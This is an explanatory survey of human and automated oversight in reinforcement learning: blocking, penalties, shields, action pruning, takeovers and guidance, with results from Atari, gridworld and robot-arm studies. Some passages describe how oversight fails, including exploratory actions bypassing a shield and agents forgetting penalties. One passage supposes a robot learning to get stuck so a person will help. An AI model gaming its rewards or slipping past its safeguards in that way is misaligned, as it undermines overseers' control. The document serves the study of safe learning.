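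Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, explain why large penalties can stop working. Once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, it stops producing new examples of it. The old examples drop out of the stored experience or become a tiny part of it, so the network gets little further training to rate the catastrophic action as bad. Eventually the agent may try it again. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that would have to hit a few pedestrians periodically to keep avoiding them.

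Saunders and colleagues tested whether the blocked agent in Pong attempted catastrophic actions because of forgetting or by chance, since A3C draws its actions at random from a set of probabilities. They counted its attempts with and without this randomness, and with learning on or off. The table gives attempts per episode.

| How the agent chose | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
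| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

In normal training, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 83 episodes. Removing the randomness from its choice of actions made attempts more frequent, which suggests that chance was not the main cause. Without randomness, the agent probably took the dangerous action every time learning briefly ranked it highest. Only switching off learning reduced the rate.

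The network's action probabilities support this explanation. After a normally trained agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Switching off learning is therefore a risky remedy, because an agent frozen when its estimate was bad would keep that estimate.

The count comes from agents that were still under blocking, so it is indirect evidence about the agents that had only penalties. But both kinds learned from the same penalty, and it is hard to see why only one would forget. If a blocked agent tries the punished action again, it receives the penalty while the paddle stays out of the zone. Unlike an agent with only penalties, it can therefore relearn to avoid the action without a catastrophe.

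Lipton and colleagues tried to repair the penalty itself. Their agent keeps a permanent store of the states that came shortly before each catastrophe. A second network, the fear model, uses this store to estimate the probability F(s′) that a new state s′ will soon lead to another one. The agent then learns from

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where λ sets the strength of the fear. Half of the fear model's training examples always come from the dangerous states, so they cannot fade from its data. In two toy environments, agents with a fear model learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely, and in the Atari game Asteroids they had fewer than agents without one. The warning has to start early enough, though. When the fear model covered only the last few steps, it marked states from which the agent could no longer escape, and it seemed not to help.

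The store gains entries only after real catastrophes, so the method protects against repeats but not against the first one. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) describes a fear-based reward intended to deter an agent from fatal states it has never entered.

Deep learning algorithms have continued to forget since 2017. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting by letting a learner train on its own predictions. These contain nothing new, so if the learner's predictions change on average, it has lost information. They found such losses in every kind of deep learning they tested, including a deep Q-network learning cart-pole, where the task never changes. In some experiments, moderate forgetting accompanied faster learning, so a designer may not want to remove it completely.

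How much an agent forgets depends on what it trains on. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned one way of parking a car and then another. Agents using PPO, a common algorithm, got worse at the first way, while agents using SAC, which trains on stored experience, kept the skill as long as the store held enough examples of it. An agent that avoids catastrophes faces the same problem, because its new experience gradually replaces the old examples of catastrophes.

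### How long a person has to watch

Saunders and colleagues estimate the cost of human oversight with a short formula:

time = (time per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

In Pong, the person spent an average of 0.8 seconds on each observation. One observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the network needed 120 of these to learn what to block. Collecting them therefore took the person about 4.4 hours (0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds).

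The second number was small only because a new agent attempts catastrophes constantly. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, and attempted catastrophes fell to about one observation in 100,000. If the person had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. Even at a tenth of a second per observation, which the researchers treat as the limit of human speed, it would have taken two weeks.

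A careful agent therefore takes a long time to supervise, and the penalties help to make it careful. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. Once the person had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed beyond that barrier and for many episodes never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting examples there would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right. They also suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes while a person is blocking them.

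Some dangers appear only late in a task. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. A person would need at least a year to watch that many frames.

Penalties also take human work if they have to come from a person. That person must recognize each catastrophe and, because the agent forgets, keep penalizing it for as long as it learns. The formula includes only the work of training a replacement for the person.

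### How far the Atari result reaches

All three catastrophes were locally avoidable, so the overseer needed no skill at the games and only had to spot a catastrophe a moment before it happened. In Pong, moving the paddle up was always enough to avoid it. Two of the researchers did the overseeing themselves and knew exactly what to block, which an outside overseer might not.

These conditions favor blocking, so its lack of failures in two games is little evidence of how it would do on harder tasks. They weaken the evidence against penalties much less. In Pong, the penalized agents went back to the punished action even though the danger was easy to recognize, they were protected at the start, and the penalty was larger than any return they could earn. The main doubt is whether a different algorithm would have done the same. A3C is especially prone to forgetting because it learns from its latest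 experience and keeps no long record of old mistakes.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments mostly show the same pattern, though a program called a shield now usually replaces the overseer. The shield estimates the risk of each available action and blocks any above a set limit.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross a grid with slippery tiles next to lava. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for slipping into the lava. Agents with only this penalty eventually scored reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training, while shielded agents fell in only a few times. The penalty was no larger than the reward for the goal, so this is a weak test of what penalties can do.

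Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, tested penalties more fairly by trying six sizes and keeping the one with the fewest violations. Their agent drives through a simulated city and must avoid pedestrians. On one map, it sometimes has to repeat its last move, as if it could not brake in time. Their shield estimates how likely a whole stretch of driving is to be safe and makes risky stretches less likely to be chosen. Agents with this shield had 79 percent fewer violations than the penalised agents when the estimates were learned during training, and 99 percent fewer when they were learned beforehand from separately collected data.

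On a larger map that required a long detour, the penalised agents never reached the goal at any of the six penalty sizes, although agents without penalties did. The penalised agents may have met so many penalties before any success that they learned to avoid the route. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call an extreme case of this the "inaction trap", in which an agent that learns only from penalties does best by doing nothing.

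Li and Shi had more success with penalties. They trained a small language model to carry out tasks with computer commands and penalised destructive ones, such as deleting a database. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, with no clear change in the low rate of completed tasks. Penalties can therefore remove most, but not all, of the harm in a modern system. Li and Shi compared these agents with agents trained only on the outcome, so the experiment does not show what blocking would have added.

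Other learners adjust to a safety limit instead of receiving a fixed penalty. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two of these with a shielded agent. Both seemed to learn the limit, but neither collected the most reward in every task. The shielded agent stayed safe throughout training.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) report the most mixed results, in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They compared a Q-learning agent that had only penalties with shielded agents in five small environments, 100 times each. In one environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can drag it in. After training with penalties alone, 99.2 percent of its episodes were unsafe, compared with about 4 percent with the standard shield. The shield brought little or no benefit in two others, one with a field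 of sinkholes and one in which an aircraft must avoid another plane. During training, the agent's random exploratory actions bypassed the shield, so it did not block every unsafe action.

Brorholt and colleagues attribute these agents' unsafe behaviour to frequent rewards that outweighed the penalties, a problem that the large penalties in Pong and Road Runner were meant to prevent. Forgetting cannot explain the behaviour, because the agents stored their Q-values in a table. Penalties can therefore fail because an agent forgets what it learned from them or because rewards outweigh them, and larger penalties address only the second problem.

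Their crossroads environment also tests a catastrophe that is not locally avoidable. The agent chooses one of two roads at the start and must follow it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other is risky but gives more reward. With penalties alone, the agent took the risky road, and 40.1 percent of its episodes were unsafe. A shield with a 100-step lookahead reduced unsafe episodes to zero but also cut the reward by nearly half. A shield with a 75-step lookahead made no difference.

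## Ways to change an action before it happens

Blocking an action overrides the agent completely, but a person can also influence the agent's choice without overriding it. Action biasing and control sharing are gentle methods because they only let earlier feedback affect the next choice. A person can constrain the agent more by narrowing its options, reversing its last step, permanently removing an action or taking over the controls.

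### Guidance in Sophie's Kitchen

Thomaz and Breazeal saw players trying to steer Sophie through its reward, so they added a separate message for steering. Dragging with the left mouse button still sent a reward. Right-clicking on an object now told Sophie to do something with it. Thomaz calls this message guidance. The new procedure, Algorithm 2, changes only how Sophie chooses an action:

1. Sophie waits 1.5 seconds for a guidance message.
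2. If a message arrives, Sophie picks at random from the actions that involve the selected object.
3. If no message arrives, Sophie chooses by its Q-values, as before.

Under Algorithm 1, a player who rewarded the empty bowl as a hint raised only the value of the turn Sophie had just made. With guidance, the player right-clicks the bowl. With empty hands, Sophie can do nothing with a bowl except pick it up, so it does that next, whatever its Q-values are.

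Eleven people trained Sophie with guidance and 17 without it. Guidance reduced the mean number of failed attempts from 18.9 to 11.8 and the mean number of actions from 816 to 368. In a separate test, an expert trained 20 agents, some with guidance and some without, following a strict procedure designed to get the best results from each method. Guidance reduced failures from 4.4 to 2.3 per agent.

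Guidance did not eliminate failures in either test, and it seems to have reduced them mainly by shortening the training. Dividing the players' mean failures by their mean actions gives about one failure in 31 actions with guidance and one in 43 without, so there is no sign that individual actions became safer. By right-clicking, a player can tell Sophie which object to use, but not which action to avoid. If Sophie is holding the eggs in front of the oven, the safe move is to turn away, but turning involves no object that the player could select.

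Players can guide an agent better if they know what it might do next. In another version of the game, Sophie looked at the objects it might use before it acted. Players then gave more guidance when Sophie had many options and less when it had few. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a version of TAMER in which the robot Nexi says its next action, "left" or "right", while it is still carrying out the previous one. The trainer judges the planned action with an extra pair of buttons, and these signals train the same model of approval as ordinary feedback. The researchers built a prototype but had not yet compared it with ordinary TAMER.

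### Undoing the last step

A negative reward can mean both that the last action was bad and that the agent should not continue from its current state. Algorithm 1 uses only the first meaning, and Thomaz added the second in Algorithm 5. A reward below −0.25 still lowers the Q-value of the last action, but it also makes Sophie reverse that action on its next move if the action can be reversed. Sophie turns back after a turn and puts down an object it has just picked up, but it cannot reverse using one object on another, as in stirring.

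This makes a difference when Sophie turns towards the oven with the eggs and the player sends a full red message. Under Algorithm 1, Sophie's next action still has a one in three chance of being the disaster. Under Algorithm 5, Sophie turns back to the table. The message comes too late to stop the turn towards the oven, but it prevents the disaster without having to change any Q-value there. Players also see Sophie respond, which may encourage them to keep using negative messages.

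Ninety-seven people played the game online, with or without the undo response.

| Mean per player | Without undo | With undo |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.40 | 3.87 |
| Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 |
| All actions | 256 | 224 |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42.0 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in total actions. Failures also fell from about one in every 37 actions to one in 51, so undo did more than shorten the training.

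Undo works only while the agent can still go back. Once the eggs are in the oven, the attempt is over. The designer also has to specify a reverse for each action, and it may not always work outside a game. For example, a robot that smashes a cup can't reverse that.

### Removing an action: pruning

Action pruning stops a bad action before the agent has ever taken it. Abel and colleagues illustrate it with a grid that contains lava. Reaching the goal earns 1, entering the lava earns −200, and every other square earns 0. When the agent tries to enter the lava, the protocol program does not send the move to the environment. The agent stays where it is and receives a reward of −200 or lower. It cannot observe that a person intervened, so it cannot distinguish the blocked lava from a wall that carries a huge penalty.

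The program stores the blocked move and blocks it automatically from then on. In a small grid, the person can stop watching after the agent has tried every catastrophic move once.

A teacher who doesn't know exactly how good each action is can still prune safely, within limits. Suppose the teacher has estimates, written Q_H, that are all within β of the true Q-values under the best policy. In each state, the teacher keeps every action for which

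Q_H(s, a) ≥ max Q_H(s, a′) − 2β

and prunes the rest. This rule never removes the best action. At worst, the teacher rates the best action β too low and another one β too high, which puts the best action 2β below the top, just inside the limit. An action that survives can be at most 4β worse than the best one: its estimate may be 2β lower, and the errors in the two estimates can hide another 2β.

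For example, let β be 1 and the teacher's estimates for three actions be 10, 8.5 and 3. The teacher keeps the first two and prunes the third. The true values of the remaining actions could be 11 and 7.5, so choosing the lower-valued one could lose 3.5 in value, which is within the limit of 4.

The result requires the teacher's estimates to be accurate to within β for every action in every state, including actions nobody has tried. Abel and colleagues state the 4β limit for the agent's whole policy, but their proof only bounds the loss from a single action, assuming the agent acts perfectly afterwards. An agent that makes such a mistake at every step can lose up to 4β / (1 − γ), which is 40β when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

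A Q-value is also an average, so the risk of a rare disaster may lower it only slightly. If a move has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing in the lava, the danger lowers its value by only about 0.2, and the rule is sure to remove the move only if β is below 0.05. Finally, the agent has to be able to stay where it is. This is easy on a grid, but a car at speed keeps moving when the program withholds a command.

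Abel and colleagues tested pruning in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong in which they made it catastrophic for the paddle to exceed a speed limit. A program, rather than a person, blocked the actions. Agents without pruning learned to avoid high speeds and were nearly as good as the pruned agents after 400,000 actions, but their total return over that period was about five times worse. In another game, the program stopped a taxi from dropping its passenger anywhere but at the destination, which sped up learning.

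### Taking over the controls

An agent still chooses from the actions that remain after pruning, but when a person takes over, it makes no choices until the person hands back control.

Quintía, Iglesias and colleagues (2013), in *Learning on Real Robots from Experience and Simple User feedback*, let a user punish a robot and take control of it with the same button. The wheeled robot had to learn to follow the wall on its right while the user watched with a wireless joystick. After pressing the button, the user drove the robot a short distance to a safe position and pressed a second button to let it continue. The robot learned nothing from the user's driving. It estimated how long it could go without punishment after each action, and preferred the actions with the longest times.

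The robot began with random actions. In a small enclosed area, it stopped making errors after six laps. In a larger test, the user punished it only on the first of three laps around a hall. In corridors it had never entered, the user then punished it only occasionally, mostly at doors. The experiment had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the takeovers contributed. The takeovers were practical partly because the robot moved at only 15 centimetres per second, so it travelled about 9 centimetres if the user took 0.6 seconds to react.

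Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, made the person's driving part of the lesson. Their system, HIL-SERL, trains robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard or assembling a shelf. Training has four parts:

1. People operate the robot to collect examples of success and failure. A classifier learns to recognize success from camera images and then supplies the task reward.
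2. A person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises while a person watches. If it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the person moves it with a SpaceMouse, a controller for three-dimensional movement.
4. The robot learns from batches of experience, half from a store of demonstrations and half from a store of practice.

The person's corrections go into both stores, while the robot's own actions go only into the practice store, so the robot trains on corrections disproportionately often. It still judges them by the task reward, so it can learn to do better than the person.

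The trained robots succeeded in every test attempt on every task. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took 6 hours. Robots that learned by imitation, with a comparable or larger amount of human data, succeeded 49.7 percent of the time on average. The amount of human control fell to zero by the end of training in the tasks for which Luo and colleagues plotted it.

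Corrections made a large difference on the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card in 48 percent of attempts and never managed to assemble a car dashboard. With corrections and far fewer demonstrations, it succeeded at both tasks in every attempt.

Another laboratory got less impressive results from HIL-SERL. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 81 percent across five tasks, with people in control for 34.3 percent of the training steps. The laboratory then added a program that monitors the robot's estimated progress. If progress stalls, the program finds a similar moment among earlier takeovers and steers the robot towards the good position that followed. Success rose to 88 percent, and human control fell to 14.6 percent of steps. The gain in success was measured over only 20 test attempts per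 task and could be due to chance, but human control fell substantially in all five tasks.

A program like this detects a lack of progress rather than danger, so it could miss a robot that is moving quickly towards its goal and is about to hit someone's hand. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a version that learns alongside the robot, with human override as a separate safety layer.

People also step in for reasons other than danger. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's actions just before a takeover were hardly worse than its other actions, but its progress had usually stalled or reversed. The frequency of takeovers is therefore a better measure of people's workload than of the number of accidents they prevent.

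### What a robot learns from being rescued

A takeover can reward the mistake that made it necessary. Suppose a robot jams a part, and a person takes over and finishes the job. The reward for success then spreads back through the person's actions to the robot's mistake, because the mistake led to a state from which the person completed the task. Luo and colleagues warn that long takeovers ending in success inflate the robot's value estimates and can make training unstable.

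The problem is worse if the robot receives a bonus for the person's corrections, as it does in Teegavarapu and colleagues' method. With a bonus of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the mistake just before the takeover would gain up to 0.9, and the robot could learn to get stuck so that someone would help. Their method avoids this by learning two sets of values, with these targets:

Task values: r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

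Values that guide the policy: r + bonus + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The bonus raises the value of the correction but never enters the task values, so it cannot spread back to the mistake. The method treats corrections as suggestions to explore because they were often worse than what a trained robot would have done. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10 to 50 percent higher than those of competing methods.

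*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses takeovers as warnings. An operator pressed a foot pedal to take control of a robot hand only when the hand was about to drop an object or leave its workspace. A network learned to predict the probability of a takeover at the next step, and the robot's policy received a penalty for actions that made one likely. Lipton and colleagues' fear model works similarly but has to learn from real catastrophes rather than near misses.

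Yin and colleagues kept this penalty out of the reward. If it were part of the reward, it would propagate back through the Q-values, and the operator's habits would distort the robot's estimates of how well its actions serve the task.

The robot succeeded in 85 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the task, compared with 60 to 83 percent for a similar method without the predictive network. Near the end of training on a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8 percent of steps, compared with 11.3 percent with the other method. However, there was only one operator and one training run for each method and task. The network also predicted rewards and the ends of episodes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the takeover penalty.

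### Attention, reaction time and handovers

The share of steps under human control understates the person's effort, because they have to watch the other steps too. Running several robots at once can spread that effort. *Recova* (2026) describes robots that learned a task through repeated rounds of correction. People took over in seven of eight attempts in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. In a later session with four stations running at once, human control accounted for 11 percent of total station time.

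If one person supervised all four stations, and each needed help 11 percent of the time independently of the others, two or more would need it at once about 6 percent of the time. That may be acceptable when a stalled robot can wait, but not when two are about to cause an accident.

An agent can wait for the person, but waiting slows it down. If every pause in Algorithm 2 runs its full 1.5 seconds, the average guided player's 368 actions include about nine minutes of waiting. Some actions are too fast to correct partway through. Luo and colleagues trained a robot to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, and they considered live corrections impractical for this task. They gave the robot 30 demonstrations instead, and it learned the task.

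At the handover, the robot may also jump suddenly to match the person's hand if the two are in different positions. *ROVE* (2026) cites evidence that such mismatches can make the robot's behaviour worse afterwards. Yin and colleagues' system prevents the jump by starting from the robot's current position and adding only the movement the person makes after taking over. A survey, *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), describes an interface, CR-DAgger, that avoids the handover by letting the person adjust the robot's movements while its policy keeps running.

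### Why blocked agents still need a penalty

If someone blocks an agent's action without penalizing it, the agent may never learn that the action was bad. Suppose the best safe action in a square next to the lava has a Q-value of 0.9, and the discount factor is also 0.9. The agent tries to enter the lava, and the program leaves it where it is with a reward of 0. The Q-learning target for entering the lava is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, almost as high as the value of the safe action. If the program instead carries out the safe action without telling the agent, the target is 0.9. The agent credits the dangerous move with the results of the safe one, so it has no reason to avoid the lava once the blocking stops.

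With a penalty of 200, the target in the first case is −199.19. Even at a learning rate of 0.1, a single blocked attempt lowers the Q-value from 0 to about −20. This is why Abel and colleagues combine blocking with a penalty, as Saunders and colleagues do in the Atari games.

When a person takes over, HIL-SERL records what the person did but does not penalize the takeover. The robot learns a better action but gets no direct signal that the one it had chosen was bad. Teegavarapu and colleagues mention an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the takeover itself as negative feedback.

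A penalty also reduces the number of catastrophic actions the overseer has to catch. If an agent attempts 1,000 such actions and the overseer misses 1 percent of them, about 10 get through. If penalties cut the attempts to 20, the expected number falls to 0.2. But an agent that rarely attempts such actions produces few examples for training the overseer's replacement, as the labour estimate for Pong showed.

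Even with a penalty, the agent may not learn why the action was bad. It observes that a certain move in a certain square brought a large penalty, but never sees what the lava would have done. If a person stops a robot from dropping a porcelain cup, the robot's model may connect the penalty with the cup's colour, its height above the floor or the open hand. Whether the robot is then careful with a wine glass depends on which of these connections it has learned, and the overseer may not find out until the robot is holding one.
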